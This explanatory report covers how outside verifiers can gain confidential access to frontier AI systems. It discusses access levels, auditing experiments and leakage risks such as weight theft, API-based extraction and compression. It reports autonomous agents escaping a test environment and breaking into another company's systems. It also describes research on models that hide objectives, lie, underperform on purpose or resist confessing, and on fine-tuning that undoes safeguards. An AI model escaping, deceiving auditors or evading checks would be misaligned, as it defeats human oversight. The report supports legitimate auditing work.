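# Confidential access for outside verifiers of proprietary AI systems

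## What an outside verifier needs to see and what a developer wants to keep secret

Confidential access lets an outside verifier examine non-public parts of an AI developer's systems, on terms that limit what the verifier may copy, remove or publish. The verifier is a person or body that the developer neither owns nor runs. Developers of the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make claims that governments, customers and insurers want confirmed, such as that a model gives no real help to someone planning a chemical attack, or that the company completed its promised tests before a release. A verifier can check some of these claims by using the product as any customer would. Checking others requires material that the developer keeps secret, such as the model's internal numbers, training records or the results of in-house tests.

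Such examinations already take place on a modest scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside verifiers had only the access of an ordinary user. The few with more access usually worked under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. In response, a letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

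Confidential access differs from public transparency, in which a company discloses information to everyone. Some writers also use "transparency" for private reports to a regulator, such as those under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Brundage and colleagues reserve the word for full publication, which is clearer. Confidential access also differs from open release of weights, in which the developer posts the trained model for anyone to download and cannot undo the release. Open release does not disclose the training data, the logs or the internal tests, so a verifier of an open model may still need confidential access to those.

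### The parts of an AI system

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well on its training material. The model becomes a system once the developer adds a user interface, safety filters and connections to data. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) draw this distinction in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty sources of information that a company could open to a verifier, from the weights to casual conversations with employees. The table below covers the main ones. Many of the reasons in it come from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which reviews what each kind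 of access helps an evaluator find and what it exposes.

| Part | What a verifier could learn from it | Why a developer guards it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: the numbers that make up the trained model | Whether the model under examination is the one customers use; how it works inside | Whoever copies them can run the model without paying for its training |
| Activations: the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes an input | Signs of deception that the answer itself does not show | They help a rival to reconstruct the design |
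| Gradients: measures of how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly | Which inputs defeat the model's defences, by calculation instead of guesswork | An attacker can run the same search |
| Output probabilities: the likelihood the model gives to each possible next word | Less noisy measurements of what the model can do | A rival can calculate the model's size and parts of its architecture from them |
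| Written reasoning: the text a model produces on the way to an answer | Whether a poor result reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance | Rivals can train their own models on it |
| Training checkpoints: copies saved during training | When a dangerous ability or habit appeared | Each is a set of weights, and the series shows how the developer trains |
| Training data | Whether the model had already seen the test questions | It is costly to assemble and may include personal data |
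| Safeguards: filters and refusal training, with versions of the model that lack them | Whether the protections hold, and what the model can do if they fail | Knowledge of their weak points is a guide to getting past them |
| Logs: records of training runs, computer use and the running system | Whether the developer trained something it did not disclose; what happened in an accident | They can hold users' data and details of security |
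| Internal test results | Whether the developer published only the favourable ones | They may describe dangerous abilities or embarrass the company |
| Staff knowledge | Whether people follow the written procedures | A verifier who serves several companies may carry know-how between them |

Practitioners classify access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on how much of its internals the verifier can inspect. This scale doesn't cover the last three rows of the table, even though many safety claims concern the company more than the model. For example, full access to the weights would not show whether managers followed their own rule on when to halt a release.

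In several rows, the verifier and the attacker want the same thing. An evaluator who tests a safety filter thoroughly ends up with a list of ways to defeat it. An evaluator measuring a model's full abilities may need a version without refusals, which Charnock and colleagues say a malicious person could use for a cyberattack. The material therefore can't be divided neatly into safe parts to show verifiers and dangerous parts to keep secret.

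### Independent verification and validation

Engineers faced an older form of this problem when contractors wrote the software for weapons and spacecraft. They responded with independent verification and validation, in which a team that is technically, managerially and financially separate from the one that built the software checks it. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) defines verification as showing that the software matches its specification, and validation as showing that it meets the operational goals. Practitioners usually do both at once.

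The reference standard is IEEE 1012, maintained by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) covers hardware and whole systems as well as software. An annex to an earlier edition (IEEE, 2005) defines independence in much the same terms as the National Research Council had used before it.

*Technical independence* means that members of the team took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where they can. If they had to share a simulator or a compiler with the developer, the Council wanted them to test it first, because a fault in a shared tool can hide a fault in the software.

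*Managerial independence* means that the team answers to a separate organisation and decides what to examine, how and when. Under IEEE's definition, the team must also be free to send its findings to the programme's managers without the developers' prior approval. Many contracts between AI companies and their evaluators would not meet this condition if they let the company edit the report.

*Financial independence* requires that somebody other than the developer control the budget. Otherwise a manager can stop an awkward analysis by moving the money elsewhere.

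NASA's *SWE-141*, a rule in its software engineering handbook, requires such a review for human spaceflight projects, projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, and some smaller projects. The reviewing body may not belong to a company associated with the developer or have even a perceived conflict of interest. NASA's own facility does the work unless the agency approves another provider. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) refers its staff to IEEE 1012 for further definitions.

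Actual arrangements often lack one kind of independence. On the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, one naval laboratory wrote the software and a separate one checked it, which the National Research Council regarded as full independence. On the Space Shuttle, the safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, outside the Shuttle programme's chain of command, but the programme partly funded its reviews. The Council judged the office managerially independent but financially dependent.

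IEEE uses "embedded" for checkers on the developer's own staff, whom it ranks lowest on all three counts. Here, an embedded verifier at an AI company is an outsider who works on the premises. This is closer to IEEE's "integrated" form, in which a separate body works alongside the developers and gives up some technical independence for faster feedback.

By these definitions, today's AI verifiers seem least independent in their management and funding. Brundage and colleagues found that they depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Government bodies do not depend on developers in this way, but their managerial independence can still be in doubt. In November 2026, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had received requests to report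 informally to a White House office.

### Why these teams read code and design records

Independent teams run the finished program, but they also read the requirements, architecture, detailed design, source code and test plans. NASA seeks direct access to contractors' code so that it can run its own analysis tools.

A test can reveal only faults that show up during the test. IEEE treats black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, as a fallback for reused software whose development records are missing. It warns that the method misses latent errors, which do not affect the outputs observed. The National Research Council adds that limited testing gives no assurance about behaviour in abnormal conditions, when a spacecraft or weapon is most likely to cause deaths.

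Reading the code also shows whether the program does anything nobody asked for, which tests of required functions cannot show. By tracing each piece of code back to a design element and a requirement, a team gathers evidence that the system contains only what its designers specified. NASA gives this as a reason for the comparison.

NASA reports that problems on the Shuttle and the International Space Station were found well into operations, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on both, and that new tools and perspectives uncover more. The US Air Force told the National Research Council that independent teams had found errors that everyone else would have missed. Both accounts come from organisations that run or pay for the reviews, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be.

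The parallel with AI is imperfect. Engineers can read source code that a colleague wrote, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading a model's weights, which training produces. To find out what the model can do, a verifier has to analyse its activations or train it further, so access to the model's internals is of little use without computing power, tools and time. Yet the worry about unspecified behaviour applies more strongly to a language model than to flight software, because nobody specified most of what the model does.

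### The conflict in three steps

The argument for confidential access has three steps, and each has met a serious objection. Public information is not enough to check some important safety claims. Publishing the missing information would do damage because it is valuable to rivals and attackers. Someone must therefore see it under restrictions to check those claims.

Brundage and colleagues give several reasons why outside verifiers need more than public access. A developer may use its most dangerous systems only in-house, where no customer can test them. It may withhold details of its safeguards or of its studies of biological weapons because publishing them would help criminals. Systems of several interacting models are hard to judge from their final output, and a capable model might deceive its examiners or underperform on purpose.

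Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, question how far this reasoning goes. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into the model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was, using size as a stand-in for computing power. The first task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, across 1,650 classifiers the researchers had built. Extra queries and computing power improved these estimates more than deeper access did. Access was decisive in the second task, which was to catch a developer who reported the model's response to a different input instead of the real response. The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models. Opening one hidden layer to the auditor was crucial, and opening more mattered much less.

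So a verifier with plenty of queries can settle some questions from outside. But the fairness result comes from simple classifiers with five input features and synthetic data, and may not apply to a frontier model. The experiments also cover only the model, and no number of queries will expose a training run that the developer never mentioned. The first premise holds best where the developer might be cheating, which is also where an outside check matters most.

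Hurel and colleagues report that companies fear theft of the weights, reverse engineering, tampering with the model, and spies or criminals who exploit a verifier's access. Google supported their work, and AI company staff took part in the workshops behind it, so the list is a better guide to what companies worry about than to how often such harm occurs. Charnock and colleagues think a leak through a verifier is unlikely and the risks are probably manageable.

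The main objection is that secrecy protects reputations as well as inventions. Charnock and colleagues list damage to a company's reputation as a risk of deeper access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they were concerned that findings could reveal trade secrets. That concern may well be sincere, but a reader who sees only the edited report cannot tell whether the company removed a design detail or a bad result.

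Confidential access works only if everyone else trusts the few people who see the evidence. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, writes that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Companies could reduce the problem by publishing more, and cryptographic proofs might one day replace the human reader for some claims. Neither would let the public judge a safeguard whose details have to stay hidden, so some reliance on experts with access seems hard to avoid.

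### Four questions about any arrangement

Access arrangements differ in what the verifier sees, who is admitted, how the developer's secrets are protected, and what the verifier may say afterwards. These choices depend on one another. A company can safely show more to people it has vetted, or in a room where they cannot copy anything, but even full access is of little use to the public if the verifier may not report any findings.

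An investigation at OpenAI in 2026 illustrates all four. The company's autonomous agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside inquiry, which was limited to seven questions agreed in advance. The investigators could not query the main model involved. Three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from their report.

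## How deep the access goes and what each depth reveals

The researchers who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents worked inside the company's offices but could not query the main model. How much a verifier can find out therefore depends less on whether it works on site than on which operations it can perform on the model, which records it can read and how long it has.

### Black, grey and white boxes

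*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds "de facto white-box" access. Each level of access in the table includes everything permitted in the rows above it.

| Access | What the verifier can reach | What this newly permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Running test sets, writing attacks by hand, searching for harmful inputs by trial and error, and trying attacks calculated on another model |
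| Grey-box | Some internals, such as certain activations or the probabilities of possible next words | Using those internals, for example to steer the search for an attack |
| De facto white-box | All internals, through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's machines | Calculating attacks from gradients, altering activations, studying internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples) |
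| White-box | The whole system, including the weights | Copying the weights |

The last two rows differ only in whether the verifier can copy the weights. A developer that fears theft has good reason to withhold the weights but much less reason to forbid analyses of them, although some results could help an attacker reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues define "outside-the-box" access as access to information that studying the model can't provide, such as source code, training data and internal test results.

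Suppose a developer claims that its model lacks the information for a key step in making a nerve agent. If a verifier with black-box access asks for the step and the model doesn't provide it, the model may lack the information, or its safety measures may be blocking the answer. Asking again may not help, because if the model gives the right answer once in a thousand tries on average, a verifier who asks a thousand times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the verifier can directly read the probability the model assigns to a short answer. With de facto white-box access, the verifier can fine-tune the model on related questions and check whether it then gives the answer. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures.

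Writers draw the boundaries between access levels in different places. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the verifier's own data as grey-box access, and call it white-box only if the verifier also chooses the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. They also treat logits, the raw scores behind the word probabilities, as grey-box, whereas Brundage and colleagues include them in their most basic level of examination. A contract for "grey-box access" is therefore open to dispute unless it lists the permitted operations.

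### Information, time and the three access levels

Besides model access, Charnock and colleagues consider two other dimensions, time and information about the model. The information covers the training data, the set-up of the deployed system, the developer's internal tests and its safeguards, each of which can be disclosed in more or less detail. For internal tests, the minimum is a bare assertion, such as OpenAI's statement to the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A fuller disclosure describes the methods and the statistical uncertainty, and the fullest includes complete reports and transcripts.

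The European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Outside verifiers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think that a verifier with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because it has to rely on ready-made tests and cannot repeat those that fail.

The dimensions of access interact: a verifier with one week will not get through a thousand pages of documents, and one with access to word probabilities needs fewer queries to get a precise result. But the dimensions are poor substitutes for each other. For example, Charnock and colleagues expect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, to be very hard to find from outside even for a verifier who has the full training data.

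They combine the three dimensions into access levels. Each level includes the one before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with training checkpoints, a version without refusals, the written reasoning, and filters that the verifier can switch off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, design of the filters | At least 20 working days | After a minor update, the verifier reruns its standard tests with the filters off |
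| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the verifier's data, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds test methods and the configuration of tools | At least 20 working days | After a large jump in ability, the verifier fine-tunes the model on biology questions to look for hidden knowledge |
| AL3 | Adds all activations and gradients, a free choice of loss function and direct access to the filters | Adds the detailed contents of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 working days | When a release depends on the result, the verifier searches the activations for signs of deliberate underperformance |

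Charnock and colleagues believed in January 2026 that developers could clearly provide AL2 access. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given British and American government testers several versions of their filters, along with details of known weaknesses. But according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside verifier had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. They worked from published information, so private arrangements may have allowed deeper access.

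Access levels describe what a verifier receives, whereas the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues describe how far a reader can trust the verifier's conclusion. At AAL-1, a verifier spends a few weeks or months on one system and largely takes the company's statements at face value. AAL-2 takes months, during which the verifier repeats some of the company's internal tests, interviews staff and checks that customers are using the same model. AAL-3 lasts years and includes white-box access to every model and the authority to examine anything. AAL-4 adds continuous checks designed to catch a company actively trying to deceive. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. A verifier can have deep access and still offer little assurance, for example if it has AL3 access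 to one model while the company secretly runs another.

### Whether deeper access finds more

In 2024, researchers differed more in emphasis than in substance about how much access verifiers need. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Such access provides evidence about the actual system, works for any design and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. They left open when a verifier needs deeper access.

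Casper and colleagues had argued earlier that year that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out, because nobody can try every input. A verifier limited to queries cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can also fix those answers and leave the underlying flaw in place. Several of the most effective black-box attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then leading models, depended on white-box calculations on an open model.

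Access to a model's internals could also help a verifier show that the model doesn't behave in a certain way. Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. Sample conversations can only suggest that it doesn't. If no classifier can predict the user's politics from the model's activations, the verifier has stronger evidence, because the model seems to lack the information it would need.

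The paper surveys techniques and doesn't measure how many more faults verifiers find with deeper access. It also acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that stood to benefit from wider access.

In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran a more direct test, an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, earning high scores in training by means its developers did not intend, and to conceal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team restricted to queries failed.

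This is suggestive, but only one team had restricted access. It lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. A later game tested whether teams could identify models that underperformed on purpose, and black-box access was again insufficient.

Access to internals would plausibly help because a model has to represent a secret internally in order to act on it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) describes a model that refused to say what gender it took the user to be, while its activations strongly indicated "female". The researchers say they picked their examples for clarity, so the demonstration does not show how often the method works.

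AuditBench is a much larger test, and its results suggest the opposite. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, in 56 versions of an open model, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour in each run. When the agent could only use ordinary chat, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

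The best tools were black-box. One supplies the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue, another has the model write the user's next message, and a third gives it plain text to complete without a chat format. On their own, these tools did no better than chat. The success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0% when a second AI model generated many varied prompts for them.

White-box tools did less well. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. A tool that altered activations to make the model more honest had the lowest success rate, 22.3%, partly because the altered models reported faults they did not have.

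One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent identified this behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs on two versions of the model by making the model write users' messages, which repeatedly mentioned Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent discover the behaviour.

Access to internals may still be useful despite AuditBench's results. The agent often failed to follow up good evidence, and a more capable investigator might have used the white-box tools better. The tools that performed best also require more than a chat window, so a verifier would have to ask for them. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The developer's training method affected the results at least as much as the investigator's depth of access.

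### Trading access against data and computing power

A developer who refuses deeper access might still offer more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues tested whether these can make up for shallower access. For their neural-network auditors, they varied depth of access, number of queries and computing power together, using an auditor's size as a proxy for computing power. A model processes its input in successive layers, and the researchers gave the auditors access to these one at a time, starting from the output.

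To measure fairness, the auditor had to estimate the difference between a classifier's average prediction for two groups. For example, if a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor was reasonably large. A larger auditor reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs, so the main difficulty is seeing enough of them.

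To make the dishonest developer's substituted response hard to spot, the researchers took it from a similar input that the model placed in the opposite class with similar confidence.

The auditor's performance was measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50, and perfect separation gives 1.

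With predictions alone, the auditor stayed at about 0.50 no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Access beyond predictions was therefore essential, but it raised the average only to about 0.69. The simulated developer also handed over genuine activations from the swapped input, so these results don't cover a developer who invents them.

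**Lies.** The researchers used recorded conversations with four open language models. In each, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. The auditor saw the question and reply but not the instructions. The table shows the largest auditor's average AUROC across the four models.

| | Reply and word probabilities only | With one hidden layer |
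|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

With access to one layer, the auditor did slightly better on 100 transcripts than it did on 3,000 without that access. Each further layer raised its score by 0.01 or less on average, and making the auditor 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035. Access helped more with some models than others. With 3,000 transcripts, going from the reply text alone to full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text.

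The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included denying knowledge of the answer to a dangerous question and choosing a wrong answer after the user announced a harmful purpose. On the second kind, detectors for two of the three models tested did no better than chance.

With hidden layers open, more training data made the detectors slightly worse on average at detecting new lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have learned to recognise the traces that an instruction to deceive leaves in the activations, rather than lying in general. If so, the 0.98 in the table overstates how well such a detector would work on a model that lies without being told to.

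### What to ask for when checking a fairness claim

Suppose a lender's supplier claims that its model's approval rates for two groups differ by no more than two percentage points. To check this, a verifier mostly needs to query the model. If it submits *m* randomly chosen cases from each group, the standard error of the measured gap is at most √(0.5/*m*). A 95% margin of error of two percentage points therefore requires about 4,800 cases per group, from solving 1.96 × √(0.5/*m*) = 0.02. A margin of five points requires about 770 per group.

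The verifier should therefore ask for a high query limit, freedom to choose its own inputs, and enough information about real applicants to make the sample representative. Access to activations would add little. The verifier should test the system as deployed, with its filters and settings, because these can change the results.

Findings from queries hold only if the answers are genuine. More queries through a channel the developer controls won't reveal whether answers have been substituted. The verifier could repeat some of its queries through an ordinary customer account and compare the results. Brundage and colleagues propose a more systematic version, in which verifiers develop statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one in use.

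The access a verifier needs also depends on how the claim is worded. "Approval rates differ by less than two points" describes the model's outputs, while "The model does not take ethnicity into account" describes how it reaches them. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests while its underlying reasoning remains biased, so a verifier checking the second claim has good reason to ask for access to the model's internals.

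### What to ask for when checking a claim about deception

A claim that a model does not deceive its users calls for more varied access. AuditBench suggests starting with cheap tools that expose few secrets. These let the verifier write the opening of the model's reply, have the model write the user's turn, and have it complete plain text. The verifier should also ask for enough computing power to try many prompts.

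Next, the verifier should request the activations from one layer near the output. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, this provided most of the benefit, so a developer reluctant to give access to the whole model could reasonably offer that layer first. But deeper layers continued to help on Mistral's model, so it would be a mistake to limit access to one layer for every model.

The verifier also needs examples in which it knows the model lied. A wrong answer doesn't prove a lie, because the model may be mistaken. One method is to establish how the model normally answers a question under neutral conditions, then ask the same question under pressure and see whether the answer changes. The examples should cover several kinds of lie, and the verifier should keep some kinds out of the detector's training to test how well the detector catches unfamiliar ones.

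Access should also include information about training. At least one of the successful teams in the 2025 game had the training data, and the AuditBench models were harder to audit when their makers had trained them more effectively not to confess. A verifier should ask whether the developer trained the model against the tests or detectors the verifier plans to use.

A high AUROC can still mean many false alarms. A detector scoring 0.98 might catch 90% of lies while flagging 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it will flag 90 of them along with 495 honest ones, so about five in six flagged replies will be honest. The verifier would have to investigate the flagged replies individually, which takes time and staff. Even then, a clean result covers only the kinds of deception the verifier tested for.

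### From test models to frontier systems

The fairness and manipulation results come from small classifiers with three hidden layers. The fairness finding probably carries over to frontier models, because it rests on ordinary sampling. The finding that the first hidden layer helps expose a swapped input is less certain to carry over, because a frontier model has many more layers and produces long texts instead of a single yes or no.

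The lie detection experiment used real language models, but they had 24 to 72 billion parameters and dated from early 2025 or earlier. AuditBench relied mainly on one 70-billion-parameter model. The model's faults came from brief, targeted training, which can leave clear traces, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours that emerge more gradually may be harder to find. Other limitations make the results too pessimistic. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound because a better auditor might get more from the same access.

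Unlike a real verifier, all these researchers also knew the right answers in advance. Developers could produce more relevant evidence by planting faults in copies of their own frontier models and inviting outside teams to look for them. Giving some teams only the weights and others only the training data would answer the question that the 2025 game left open.

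## What can leak, and how much an export limit stops

Deeper access lets a verifier check more claims, but it also exposes more information to theft. Leakage is the escape of protected information through an access arrangement, whether by theft, by inference from the model's outputs or in a person's memory. It can happen even when the verifier is honest, for example if an intruder steals the verifier's password. Leakage takes five main forms, which depend on different kinds of access and call for different safeguards.

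| Form of leakage | Access that makes it possible | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | A file of the weights, or control of a machine that holds them | Keeping the weights on the developer's machines and capping the data that can leave |
| Inferring parts of the model from its outputs | Output probabilities, or settings that shift them, over many queries | Returning fewer numbers and watching for unusual queries |
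| Training an imitation on its answers | Answers in bulk, especially with the written reasoning | Query limits and a contractual ban on saving answers for training |
| Exposing training methods or safeguard weaknesses | Internal documents, training data, test results and filters | Showing only what the task requires, with agreed rules for handling findings |
| Carrying know-how to a rival | Long contact with staff and internal work | Nondisclosure terms, limits on work for competitors and screening of people |

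Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and rated the risks of each kind of access. They rated the risk of theft high for read access to a model's internals and medium for ordinary queries. They rated permission to change the weights the most dangerous overall, largely because a saboteur could plant a backdoor. A developer can contain that danger by letting the verifier fine-tune a separate copy and deleting that copy afterwards. The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

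### What outputs reveal about a model's interior

In 2024, researchers showed that ordinary paid access to a commercial language model could reveal exact facts about its design. The last layer of such a model turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The length of that list is the hidden dimension, which developers often keep secret because it tends to rise with the model's total size. A few thousand internal numbers determine perhaps 100,000 scores, so the scores follow a pattern that depends on the hidden dimension.

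In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this pattern to find the hidden dimensions of two older OpenAI models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048). For less than $20, they also recovered the whole final layer of both models, except for a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from outputs alone. They found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo as well. OpenAI, which had approved the experiments, confirmed that number and asked them not to publish it.

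The result alarmed developers more than it damaged them. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond the final layer, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing that layer. A model with a trillion weights, a hidden dimension of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, would have a billion weights in that layer, or a thousandth of the total.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the method harder or more expensive. It had relied on output probabilities and on "logit bias", a setting that let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 most commercial providers had removed that setting and revealed only the probability of the token the model produced. The change may be less complete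 than that, because *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models still expose scores for the 20 most likely tokens.

Ellis and colleagues found that restricted interfaces still reveal a model's approximate size. They combined the one probability these interfaces still return with measurements of response time, and tested the method on 32 open models. Their estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with more than three billion weights, estimates of total size were off by about 53%. The method needed more than 200 billion tokens for a large model, which would cost more than $200,000 at an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens.

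Hiding the probabilities altogether may not be enough if customers can still adjust them. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered the output layer of a small model from the tokens alone, again up to a mathematical transformation. They also found that rounding in the computer's arithmetic leaks extra information about the scores, and they tested a countermeasure that stopped this leak.

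A verifier who receives full word probabilities therefore gets information that providers have partly withdrawn from customers. This gives providers a reason to monitor the verifier's queries, but only a weak reason to refuse access, because the known methods reveal a model's dimensions and one layer, far less than a working copy.

### Imitation

A rival can train its own model on another model's answers without access to that model's internals, which is called distillation. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through large-scale automated queries to OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues note that the allegation concerned abuse of the ordinary customer interface, not a break-in.

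Restricting access to output probabilities does little to prevent imitation. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to copy a Qwen3 model's mathematical reasoning. An imitator trained on the scores of only the most likely tokens recovered 12% of that ability, and one trained on every token's score recovered 56%. An imitator trained on answers the original had generated recovered 96%. The experiment covered only one model and one skill. Imitations of a model's general abilities have typically performed much worse than the original, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

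Any customer can collect answers, so a verifier adds much to this risk only if it receives something customers do not, such as the full written reasoning or a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Even then, answers to a few thousand test questions would be a small training set. The developer can cap the number of queries and forbid the verifier from keeping transcripts for training.

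### An export limit in numbers

An export limit restricts how much data, and what kind, may leave the controlled environment. As Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method.

For example, a model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would fill 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. If at most 1 gigabyte could leave each day, copying all the weights would take at least 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. By then the model would probably be obsolete.

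The same limit restricts activations. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 activations per token, every token yields a million numbers, or 2 megabytes. A passage of 1,000 tokens yields 2 gigabytes, twice the daily limit.

The table compares this limit with one a thousand times stricter.

| What leaves | Size | Days at 1 gigabyte a day | Days at 1 megabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
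| Weights compressed 16 times | 125 gigabytes | 125 | 125,000 |
| Weights compressed 100 times | 20 gigabytes | 20 | 20,000 |
| All activations for 1,000 tokens | 2 gigabytes | 2 | 2,000 |
| One layer's activations for 1,000 tokens | 20 megabytes | 0.02 | 20 |
| 10,000 test scores of four bytes each | 40 kilobytes | Less than 0.001 | 0.04 |
| A secret that fits in one sentence | 100 bytes | Less than 0.001 | Less than 0.001 |

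The rows on compression matter because a thief does not need a perfect copy. Brown and colleagues found that weights can shrink by a factor of 16 to 100 if the thief retrains the model afterwards. In their main test, a model with 1.5 billion weights lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a general knowledge test after 16-fold compression and retraining. The retraining used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. Their main tests used small models, and the case for higher ratios is based partly on signs that larger models compress better.

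Compression also shortens the time the developer has to notice a theft. In Brown and colleagues' model of an attack, the defender has a fixed probability *p* of detecting the thief each day, so a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1%, the chance of success is about two in a billion for a theft that takes 2,000 days, 28% for one that takes 125 days, and 82% for one that takes 20 days. The 1-gigabyte limit that seemed safe for uncompressed weights is therefore too high if the thief compresses them well.

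A developer can set a much stricter export limit for a verifier than for its commercial service. Servers that answer the public often have to send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), and an intruder could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. The paper proposes rerunning the model to check whether it would have produced the same text. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, this cut the share of traffic that could carry stolen weights to below 0.5%, which would slow a thief by a factor of more than 200.

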